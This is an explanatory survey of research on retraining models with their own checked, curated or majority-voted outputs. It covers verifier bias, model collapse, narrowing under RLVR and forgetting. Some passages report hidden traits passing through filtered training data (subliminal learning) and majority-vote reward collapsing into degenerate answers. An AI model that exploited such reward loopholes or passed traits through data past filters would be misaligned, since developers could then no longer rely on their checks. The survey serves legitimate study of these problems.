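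If each round halves the distance to 2.3, the estimates run 1.5, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, stays there as the estimate passes the correct value of 2, and then rises towards 0.3. Nothing in the loop stops the estimate at 2, because the verifier accepts or rejects outputs based only on its own interval.

Yi and colleagues prove that this happens with any verifier of this kind. Apart from noise, each round on average multiplies the estimate's distance from the verifier's centre by at most some factor ρ below 1. If the number of accepted outputs keeps growing, the noise vanishes and the estimate converges to that centre. If the number stays at n, the estimate in the example ends up fluctuating around 2.3 with a variance of about 0.67/n. Without a verifier, the variance would keep growing, as in the earlier regression. Even a biased verifier therefore keeps the error bounded,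 but it also determines where the model ends up.

The radius affects only how fast the estimate moves. If the verifier accepted outputs within 0.5 of its centre, the estimate would jump from 1.5 to 2.24 in one round. If it accepted outputs within 3, the first round would close less than 5 per cent of the gap. A developer with a lenient verifier therefore has more time to stop near the correct value, but needs other information to know when to stop.

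The interval must have two ends, however. Yi and colleagues also consider a verifier that rejects outputs only for being too high. Each round cuts off the top of the bell curve and lowers the average, so the estimate falls without bound. A verifier that checks for only one kind of error could cause similar drift.

These results assume that the developer discards the older data. If the developer instead kept all the earlier data and added an equal-sized batch of accepted outputs each round, the drift in the example would slow but not stop. The estimate would pass 2 after about eight retrainings and reach 2.21 after 99. Fresh human data would help more. If it made up half of each round's training data, the estimate would settle at 2.1, a third as far from the correct value as the verifier's centre is.

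### When stricter checking does not help

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* removes the bias by centring the verifier on the correct weights. The initial error then shrinks by at least a constant factor each round if the verifier's threshold is small compared with the noise in the model's outputs, but it can shrink very slowly if the threshold is much larger than the noise.

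Even this ideal verifier can be too strict. Fewer outputs then pass, which makes the retrained model noisier, and those that pass may mainly answer questions the model already answers well. The verifier also helps only if the model's answers vary. In the extreme case where the model adds no noise and returns its exact predictions, refitting to them changes nothing, as in the ordinary regression, even if the verifier discards some of them.

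Strict filtering is also riskier when the developer updates only some of the weights, because errors in the fixed weights affect both which outputs pass and how the updated weights adjust. In a test where a model rated how similar two sentences are and human ratings served as the verifier, an intermediate threshold gave the lowest error whether the developer updated all the weights or half of them. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports a related trade-off for the language model Qwen3-4B. Stricter filtering improved the quality of the training data, but helped only if the model generated enough answers to keep a broad range of questions.

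### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the loop on an image generator that had learned from only 500 handwritten digits. The verifier was a separate network trained on up to 60,000 real digits to tell them from generated ones. In each round, they kept the 10 per cent of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic, and retrained the generator on them.

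After 40 rounds with the strongest verifier, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. The same type of generator scored 17.56 after training on all 60,000 real digits. Without a verifier, the images deteriorated severely. Verifiers trained on less real data brought smaller gains, and the weakest led to an early plateau or a decline. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* describes the same danger in groups of hospitals, where each verifier may have access to only a small, unrepresentative part of the data.

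Another measure, which estimates how improbable real test digits are under the model, improved for about 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, as in the example. By round 50 it was about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real digits. The final value was similar whether the developer added 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images per round, which suggests that the verifier, rather than the amount of data, set the limit. The images continued to look sharper even as this measure worsened. The verifier probably favoured typical, clear digits over unusual ones.

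The improvement also depended on the verifier having seen far more real digits than the generator. When the generator started with all 60,000 real digits, filtering prevented collapse but brought no improvement. Preventing collapse may not require outside knowledge. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that checks its own outputs.

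Yi and colleagues also retrained SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million weights, on summaries of news articles. They first trained it on an eighth of a human-written dataset. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and they retrained it on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Its test score rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, the score stayed near its starting value. This supports the claim that verified outputs can improve a language model, but it does not test drift towards a biased verifier, because the verifier compared outputs with the human summaries and used the same measure as the final test.

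### A sharp threshold for yes-or-no labels

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, reach a more abrupt conclusion about classifiers with two labels. A generator labels examples, getting a share p of them wrong. The verifier keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a new classifier trained on the kept labels is perfectly accurate if p is below

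p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and wrong about everything if p is above it.

Suppose the verifier keeps 90 per cent of correct labels and 30 per cent of wrong ones, so p* is 0.75. If the generator is wrong 70 per cent of the time, then out of every 100 labels the verifier keeps 27 correct and 21 wrong. Because most of the kept labels are correct, the classifier learns the correct rule with unlimited data, even though most of the generator's labels were wrong. If the generator is wrong 80 per cent of the time, the verifier keeps 18 correct labels and 24 wrong ones, and the classifier learns the reverse of the correct rule.

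The switch is less abrupt with finite data. In one simulation with a weak verifier, about 10,000 accepted examples gave better results than a larger number. Feng and colleagues also trained a network to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. Its answers were correct to within 1 per cent for 20 per cent of the matrices. At least one of its top 50 candidate answers was that accurate for 60 per cent of the matrices, but the candidate with the highest predicted probability was that accurate for only 19 per cent. Retraining on 10 million unverified answers made the network less accurate, while retraining on answers selected by a perfect verifier nearly doubled its accuracy.

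When Feng and colleagues made the verifier less reliable, retraining still improved on the original network until the verifier accepted about half of the wrong answers, which corresponds to a p* of about 0.65. Because the network was wrong about 80 per cent of the time, the formula would have required a p* above 0.8. Wrong eigenvalues can differ from one another, unlike wrong answers to a yes-or-no question, so retraining can probably help even when they are in the majority.

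A better model is not always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and had a fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better ones itself, select among them. Retraining on the selected summaries worked no better than retraining on a random choice. Llama-2's own selection worked better, and the model retrained on it outperformed the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favoured summaries that were easy to learn from, and the articles included many that the original model had not trained on.

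### Selecting what people prefer

People who choose between outputs often have no correct answer in mind. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and one public dataset contains only pictures that users chose to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that retrains on such choices. Each picture has a reward r, and a person chooses it from the candidates with probability proportional to eʳ.

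Suppose a model produces equal numbers of landscapes and portraits, and people are twice as likely to choose a given landscape as a given portrait. With many candidates to choose from, each round of retraining doubles the ratio of landscapes to portraits. Landscapes make up 67 per cent of the output after one round, 80 per cent after two and 99.9 per cent after ten, even though nobody wanted the portraits to disappear.

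Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of eʳ, where r is an output's reward, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. It can therefore stop rising only when every output has the same reward. The model ends up producing only the most preferred outputs, in the same relative proportions as at the start. In an experiment with small photographs of ten kinds of object, they selected for pictures that a classifier recognised as planes, and within ten rounds the model produced almost nothing else. Even when they selected for the classifier's confidence, whatever the category, the categories became increasingly uneven. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the categories stayed roughly even and the reward still rose before levelling off.

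*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the analysis to people whose tastes differ. It considers retraining with and without reference data, which can be real data or outputs of the original model. Without reference data, a tiny change in average taste can change the final result completely. If people preferred landscapes by 1 per cent, the model would eventually produce only landscapes, and if they preferred portraits by 1 per cent, only portraits. A large enough share of reference data prevents this. With four candidates, Zhao and colleagues can guarantee stability when that share exceeds three quarters. In the example with a two-to-one preference and many candidates, a reference share of one half would hold landscapes at 64 per cent.

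### Why the conclusions differ

Feng and colleagues find a threshold because they study a choice between two labels with unlimited data, where a small majority of correct labels works as well as a large one. In Yi and colleagues' regression, every accepted output shifts an average, so accuracy changes gradually with the verifier's bias. The threshold result also covers only one round of retraining and describes a verifier by how often it accepts correct and wrong labels, so it has nothing corresponding to a centre towards which errors could build up.

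The contrast with Ferbach and colleagues arises because Yi and colleagues keep the width of the bell curve fixed. The accepted outputs in the example are less varied than the generated ones, but the next model spreads its outputs as widely as before, around a new estimate. The loop therefore cannot lose variety, and there are outputs for the verifier to reject in every round.

A more flexible model could copy the accepted outputs exactly. Its first retraining would still raise the average from 1.5 to 1.9, but all its later outputs would fall between 0.9 and 3.7, so the verifier would accept every one and the average would stay at 1.9. The average therefore drifts to 2.3 only if the model keeps producing outputs that the verifier rejects.

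Selection continues in a different way when people choose their favourites, because they always prefer some acceptable outputs to others. A flexible model then keeps changing until all its outputs are equally preferred. Yi and colleagues test a theory of fixed acceptance limits by keeping the top 10 per cent of generated digits, but this is also a relative choice. That may be why the digits became clearer while the model became worse at accounting for the full range of real handwriting.

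## Language models trained on their own answers after checking them

The verifiers in the last section sometimes accepted wrong outputs, and repeated retraining then built their errors into the model. A proof checker nearly removes this problem. Lean, a widely used one, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier theorems.

### Adding a proved lemma

A lemma is a proved theorem that helps to prove something else. Adding a lemma to the premises never removes a conclusion, because ordinary mathematical logic is monotonic. It never adds a conclusion either, because replacing the lemma with its own proof turns any proof that uses it into a longer proof from the axioms alone. The set of provable theorems therefore satisfies cumulativity exactly, no matter how many lemmas a system records or in what order.

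A program that searches for proofs has limited time, however, so adding a lemma can change which theorems it finds. Suppose the program has five possible moves at each step and can try 20 million sequences of moves. It can find a ten-step proof, since there are about 10 million sequences of that length, but not a twelve-step one, since there are 244 million. Adding a lemma gives it a sixth possible move and shortens the twelve-step proof to eight steps. The program can now find that proof, because there are only 1.7 million eight-step sequences. But if the lemma doesn't shorten the ten-step proof, the program loses that theorem, because there are now 60 million ten-step sequences to search. The same theorems are provable as before, but the program has gained one, which violates cut, and lost another, which violates cautious monotonicity.

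The same thing can happen in Lean. Its simplifier rewrites expressions using equations that users have marked, replacing the left side of each equation with the right. Marking a useful equation lets the simplifier solve new problems. But if someone marks both a(b + c) = ab + ac and its reverse, the simplifier can expand and regroup the same expression until it reaches its limit and fails. Both equations are true, and neither changes what Lean would accept as a proof.

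Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, uses a neural network to guide its search for proofs in Lean, and trains the network on the proofs that Lean verifies. Training does not affect which theorems are provable, but it can change which steps the network tries, so learning from one proof can help or hinder the search for another.

### Sample, check, reinforce

Language models mostly reason in ordinary prose, which Lean cannot check, so developers often check only the final answer. Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, STaR, in 2022. A model writes out its reasoning for a set of questions, and the developers fine-tune it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. For questions the model got wrong, they show it the correct answer, ask for reasoning that leads there, and add that reasoning to the training data with the hint removed. They repeat the process,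 using the improved model to write the reasoning but starting each round of fine-tuning from the original weights.

Developers now more often use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual checks as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or running code against tests. The reward therefore depends on something outside the model rather than on agreement among its own answers.

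In a common version called GRPO, the model samples a group of answers to each question. Answer i has a reward rᵢ of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails, and an *advantage* of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

with both statistics taken over the group. Training then adjusts the weights to increase the sum of Aᵢ × log(probability of answer i), usually with a limit on how far one update can go. This makes answers with a positive advantage likelier and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model then samples new answers, and the cycle repeats.

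Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and two of eight sampled answers correctly give 408. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight answers were correct or all eight were wrong, every reward would equal the mean, so the model would learn nothing from the question.

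Correct answers can also differ in method. Suppose a model asked for 17 × 24 calculates 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 in 20 per cent of its attempts, uses the difference of squares 20.5² − 3.5² in 5 per cent, and gets the other 75 per cent wrong. If a developer collected many correct attempts and retrained the model to match them exactly, the two methods would keep their four-to-one ratio, and their shares would rise to 80 and 20 per cent.

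Small reinforcement steps have a different effect, because the model samples the common method more often and so reinforces it more often. In the simplest version, the model has one adjustable score for each of the three outcomes, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If you follow the average update until 99 per cent of attempts are correct, the model uses the common method in about 97 per cent of attempts and the difference of squares in only 2 per cent. Although the check made no mistakes, the model has almost stopped using a correct method that it might need for another question.

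### What happens to other subjects

Training on one subject can also damage a model's abilities in others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from answers supplied by an outside source. They trained a Qwen language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they tried many training settings with both methods and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

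Models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly the same scores on unrelated benchmarks as they learned the new task. Models that learned it equally well through supervised fine-tuning lost much more of their earlier ability, and the loss was largest after training on mathematics.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and penalises wrong ones. To find out which difference mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on its own correct answers to the science questions without penalising the wrong ones. This method is close to STaR, except that the model samples new answers after every update. It preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO did. A method that used outside answers and penalised wrong ones led to about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. So the protection seems to come from training on the model's own outputs.

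Their explanation is that such training changes the model's answers less. They measure the change with *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. In the multiplication example, refitting to the model's own correct attempts gives a divergence of 1.4 from the original. Refitting to outside answers that all use the difference of squares gives 3.0, although both refitted models would always be right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among models that are always right, the one that keeps the original model's correct outputs in their original proportions has the smallest divergence.

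Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones. Divergence on the digits accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. They measured divergence in the opposite direction from the one used in the proof, and this predicted forgetting slightly better. When they chose supervised labels that minimised the divergence, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. The researchers do not know why a larger change on the new task disrupts old abilities, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

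### Questions that go from right to wrong

A model's benchmark score can stay level while its individual answers change, so Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, counted the questions that models answered correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards. For each of 13 models, these made up between 6 and 16 per cent of all questions, averaged over three benchmarks. Some of the models had learned from other models' answers instead of their own. DeepScaleR-1.5B, which learned from its own answers by reinforcement, improved from 48.3 to 53.5 per cent on olympiad problems. It newly solved 11.6 per cent of the problems but no longer solved 6.4 per cent that it had answered correctly before.

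Some of these changes are due to luck. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, DeepScaleR went from right to wrong on 15.7 per cent of the questions, while its score rose from 35.4 to 36.9 per cent. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) corrects for guessing. A model that gets 64.6 per cent of four-option questions wrong has probably guessed a third as many correctly, or 21.5 per cent. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 63.1 per cent gives 13.6 per cent of questions that would go from right to wrong by chance. That leaves only about 2 percentage points as evidence of forgetting. The olympiad problems are much harder to guess, so the 6.4 per cent is better evidence.

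Harmon and colleagues applied their correction to nearly 30 comparisons of models before and after further training. Training base models to reason brought large gains in mathematics and logic and usually caused little forgetting, but the losses were moderate for general knowledge and large for questions about culture. The researchers did not separate reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning because both showed similar patterns. They note that a model may still have the knowledge but no longer produce it in response to the same prompt.

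### One attempt and many attempts

Testing a model once per question also doesn't show what it could do with more attempts. A common measure, *pass@k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of two problems in one attempt. With 256 attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of solving each. If training raises its chance on one problem to 50 per cent and lowers the other to zero, its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2 to 25 per cent. But it can now solve only one of the two problems, however often it tries.

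Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved within 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
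| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

They found similar reversals in programming and visual reasoning, where the trained model did better with few attempts and the original did better with many. They also listed which problems each model could solve. On a 30-question mathematics competition, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a range of about 50 programming problems, a trained model could no longer solve four that the original had solved, but it solved one that the original had not.

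With so many attempts, a model might reach some correct answers by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on school mathematics problems that the models solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Programming tests are also very hard to pass by guessing.

Lower randomness explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature until the trained model's outputs were as varied as the original's, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the original within many attempts. They also penalised the model for moving away from its original probabilities, which left success on one attempt about the same but greatly reduced success within 128 attempts. Staying close to the original model may therefore protect ability in other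 subjects, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, without protecting rare solutions in the subject the model is learning.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes existing solutions more reliable but does not create new ways of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's answers did increase the number of problems a model could solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, also found that more questions lost a correct solution than gained one. In some models, individual tokens became less predictable while final answers became more uniform, so varied wording does not reliably show that a model still reaches varied answers.

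### Gains behind the net loss

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a model solved fewer problems overall after training, though it solved some that it had not solved before. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on 976 others, with 256 attempts at each. Of the 711 that the original model had solved at least once, the trained model failed on 152 (21 per cent). Of the 265 that the original had never solved, the trained model solved 38 (14 per cent).

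A problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts can easily move between these groups by chance. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had at least five correct attempts before training. If training had not changed the chance of success, five successes would all have come before training only about 3 per cent of the time. Only three of the 38 gained problems had at least five correct attempts after training, so the evidence for gains is weaker than for losses.

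Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts during training, and whose true success rate is also one in eight, is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem cannot increase the number of problems the model can solve, but it can concentrate probability on the most common solutions, as in the multiplication example. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average success on two benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent for a single attempt but fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent within 256 attempts.

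They then trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO would provide no training signal on these problems, so they penalised every wrong answer, which moves probability towards answers the model had not sampled. On two difficult benchmarks, the trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the original did.

A fuller version gives more weight to problems the model solves less often and ignores those it solves in at least four of its eight attempts. This version matched or slightly exceeded the original model's success rate within 256 attempts on three benchmarks, and raised it from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on the fourth, a gain of three problems out of 30. Success on one attempt improved on all four, though usually by less than with the standard methods. Training on checked answers therefore need not cause narrowing, at least for this model. Chen and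 colleagues ran each method only once, on a single training set.

Two papers from November 2026 help explain why results differ. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied an image classifier that had seen some digits much more often than others. Reinforcement learning on the common digits narrowed the range of what it could recognise when given several attempts. Training on the rare digits widened this range at first, but the classifier later forgot the common ones. The range did not narrow for a classifier that started from random weights. Their experiments with language models also showed gains on hard problems and forgetting on easy ones after long training. They argue that gains outweigh losses in unfamiliar subjects, where the model has little to forget, and that the reverse can happen in subjects it already knows well.

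Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found no narrowing in OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion weights. Over 13 checkpoints, its success on school mathematics rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent on one attempt and from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent within 256 attempts. They also trained small classifiers to detect reasoning errors from the model's internal activity, and these were about equally accurate at every checkpoint. They conclude that the model learned to use its best existing reasoning first. That is plausible for the 94.5 per cent of problems it could already solve, but the small rise within 256 attempts may mean that it also learned to solve a few new ones.

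### Checked answers and the three standards

Training on checked answers clearly fails cumulativity, the strictest standard. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model lost some solutions and gained others, and Li and colleagues found the same for single answers. A library of proved lemmas meets this standard for what is provable, but a search that uses the library may not.

RLVR also lacks the martingale property, because the check is meant to make correct answers more likely. The remaining standard is that accuracy does not fall. Most of these experiments meet it when the model gets one attempt at the kind of problem it trained on. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, accuracy on unrelated subjects also falls only slightly. But the model often becomes less likely to solve a problem at least once in hundreds of attempts. That loss matters most to a developer who can check many attempts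 and keep a correct one, as in theorem proving, while someone who asks a question once would mainly notice the improvement.

### What a correctness check does not see

Checking only the final answer does not show whether the reasoning was sound. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that begins a problem correctly, makes serious mistakes while counting the cases, and is still rewarded because its final answer is right. On one group of problems, the model's reasoning did not improve during training, even though it was sometimes rewarded for correct answers. Lean would reject a proof with such mistakes because it checks every step.

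Even a check of every step would miss traits that have nothing to do with correctness. One example is the preference for owls described earlier, from an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this kind of experiment with several animals:

1. They instructed a teacher model to love an animal, such as wolves, and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
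2. They discarded every output that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 examples.
3. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these examples, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked this student model about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts with 100 answers to each.

The student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and in up to 50.4 per cent afterwards. The filter had worked as intended, since no example mentioned an animal, but the instruction had slightly changed which numbers the teacher generated. The same weights in a network can affect both numbers and animals, so adjusting them to reproduce the teacher's numbers can also reproduce its preference.

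The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The *rank* of this addition limits how complex the change can be. Wolves appeared in 1.0 per cent of answers at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. The best rank also varied by animal, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank they tried.

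The result also depended on the prompt. The 50.4 per cent came from a student that saw the same introductory text, which named the model as Qwen, in both training and testing. When the test omitted that text, the figure was 12.9 per cent. When the text named the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9 per cent at rank 8.

Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unreliable way for traits to pass between models. They tested small open models and found no effect in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but they fine-tuned those through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose the service's training method, so it is unclear whether the dependence on LoRA extends to those models. The teacher in these experiments was also explicitly instructed to favour an animal, so the results do not show how often an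 ordinary model's unintended traits would pass to its successor through correct answers.

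## A model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer

Training on checked answers requires a known solution or a test for every question. A developer who has neither can use the model's own samples instead, by treating the most common answer as if it were correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call this Self-Rewarded Training. Each step of the *majority-vote reward* works as follows:

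1. The current model writes several solutions to each question in a batch. Shafayat and colleagues usually used 16 questions and 32 solutions to each.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and finds the most common one. Solutions without a readable answer have no vote.
3. Every solution with the most common answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded solutions likelier, and the updated model writes the solutions for the next batch.

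Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 eight times. Two answers are 408, which is correct, three are 398, and the other three are all different, so 398 wins the vote. Each 398 then gets an advantage of 1.29 and each 408 gets −0.77, which trains the model away from the correct answer on this question. If the answers were checked against the correct product instead, each 408 would get 1.73.

Majority voting needs no answer key, so a developer can train a model on the same questions it will be tested on. This method is called test-time reinforcement learning.

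### Early gains, then one answer to everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on three competitions that were not in the training data. The model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training, whichever set it trained on. With two of the sets, its peak accuracy matched that from training on true answers.

When the model trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. As accuracy fell, agreement among the samples and the model's divergence from its original probabilities both rose suddenly. After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every question, surrounded by meaningless text. One complete solution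 was the word "espionage" and the answer 1. Accuracy also collapsed when a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, trained on DAPO, and when Qwen2.5-Math-7B made more than two passes over an easier set.

The reward permits this outcome. With many samples, the average reward on a question equals the probability of the model's most common answer, so it reaches its maximum whenever the model always gives the same answer to that question, right or wrong. A model that solved every problem would earn the maximum, but so would a model that answered 1 to everything. The second is probably much easier to learn, because it doesn't require reading the question. Once the model answers 1 to everything, every solution gets the same reward, so the vote provides no signal to change.

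In a similar collapse, the model's reasoning stayed largely intact, but training taught it to report a different final answer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved temporarily, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, when asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration, it correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Both solutions received the full reward because all the model's samples agreed.

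### How wrong votes can produce right answers

The early gains are harder to explain than the collapse. On a single question, rewarding the majority answer can only make that answer more common, much as the coin predictor strengthened its belief in heads by always recording "heads". This should happen even when the answer is wrong.

But training also corrects wrong majorities. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a majority-vote reward and tested it on 134 difficult mathematics problems, almost none of which were in its training data. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those (20 per cent), whereas chance variation in sampling alone would have corrected about 7 per cent. On the other 68 problems, the majority answer went from right to wrong only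 3 times, fewer than expected by chance.

Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at whole batches of questions. For each question, reinforcement learning computes a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the weights to increase the reward on that question. It then adds the gradients for the whole batch, 256 questions in this experiment, and changes the weights in the combined direction. In the three models they measured, with batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient caused less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions' gradients caused the rest.

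A wrong majority answer therefore has little effect on how the model answers that question. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions they analysed. They estimated that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of those questions.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer works only if the wrong votes do not all push the weights in the same direction. If you take 100 steps in random directions, you usually end up only about 10 steps from where you started, rather than the 100 you would cover in a straight line. The gradients from true answers partly share a direction, perhaps because the same good habits help with many questions. If the errors from wrong votes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel as the shared part of the true answers' gradients adds up.

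### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues compare the majority-vote update with the update that true answers would have produced from the same solutions. Suppose true answers would move the weights 10 units north, and the vote moves them 9 units north and 3 units east. The missing unit north is *shrinkage*, here 10 per cent, and it mainly slows learning. The movement east is *misdirection*, here 0.3 times the size of the true update, and it changes what the model learns.

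If R is the relative size of the misdirection, then

R² = ε × (sₑ²/s₉²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ₉).

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong majority. The subscript e marks the sideways errors from wrong votes, and the subscript 9 marks the gradients from true answers. Their typical sizes are given by s, and ρ measures how closely they align from one question to another, where zero means they share no direction.

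Suppose 30 per cent of the votes are wrong, the errors are as large as the true gradients, and ρ₉ is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured on questions with a correct majority. The misdirection is then:

| Errors from different questions | 256 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρₑ = 0) | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| As aligned as the true gradients (ρₑ = 0.02) | 0.35 | 0.30 |

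Larger batches can make the misdirection from unrelated errors as small as you like, however many votes are wrong. When errors are aligned, no batch size can bring misdirection below a minimum, which is 0.30 in this example. But the formula doesn't measure shrinkage, so the model could still learn very little from a large batch of mostly wrong votes.

### Measurements on five models

Wilson and colleagues tested whether real voting errors are unrelated. They measured the cosine of the angle between updates, which is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Even two updates from true answers differ if they come from different questions, so they split each model's questions in half and compared updates across the halves.

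| Model | Two true-answer updates | Majority-vote and true-answer updates | Estimate for unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The last column corrects for noise from the limited number of questions. Sampling error can push its values slightly above 1, and the 95 per cent interval includes 1 for every model. So before training, rewarding majority votes and rewarding true answers push all five models in almost the same direction on average. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the voting errors were also about as unrelated to one another as the gradients from a completely random reward.

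These comparisons leave out questions on which the model's solutions were all correct or all wrong, because a true check gives no update for them. When the solutions are all wrong, a majority vote can still produce an update by rewarding the most common wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was 0.985, still consistent with 1. But the misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75, so an actual majority-vote update contains much more unhelpful movement than the table suggests.

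They also corrupted the true labels of solutions by Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version, they flipped a share of the labels at random. In the other, they flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest wrong solutions as correct.

| Share of labels flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.00 | 0.77 |
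| 20 per cent | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30 per cent | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips do not change the direction of the average update, because correct solutions still get a higher average reward than wrong ones on every question. If 30 per cent of labels flip, a correct solution has an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one has 0.3. The gap is 0.4 instead of 1, so the average update shrinks to 40 per cent of its size. Flips based on length instead reward short solutions on every question, and at 30 per cent this shared error outweighs the reward for being correct.

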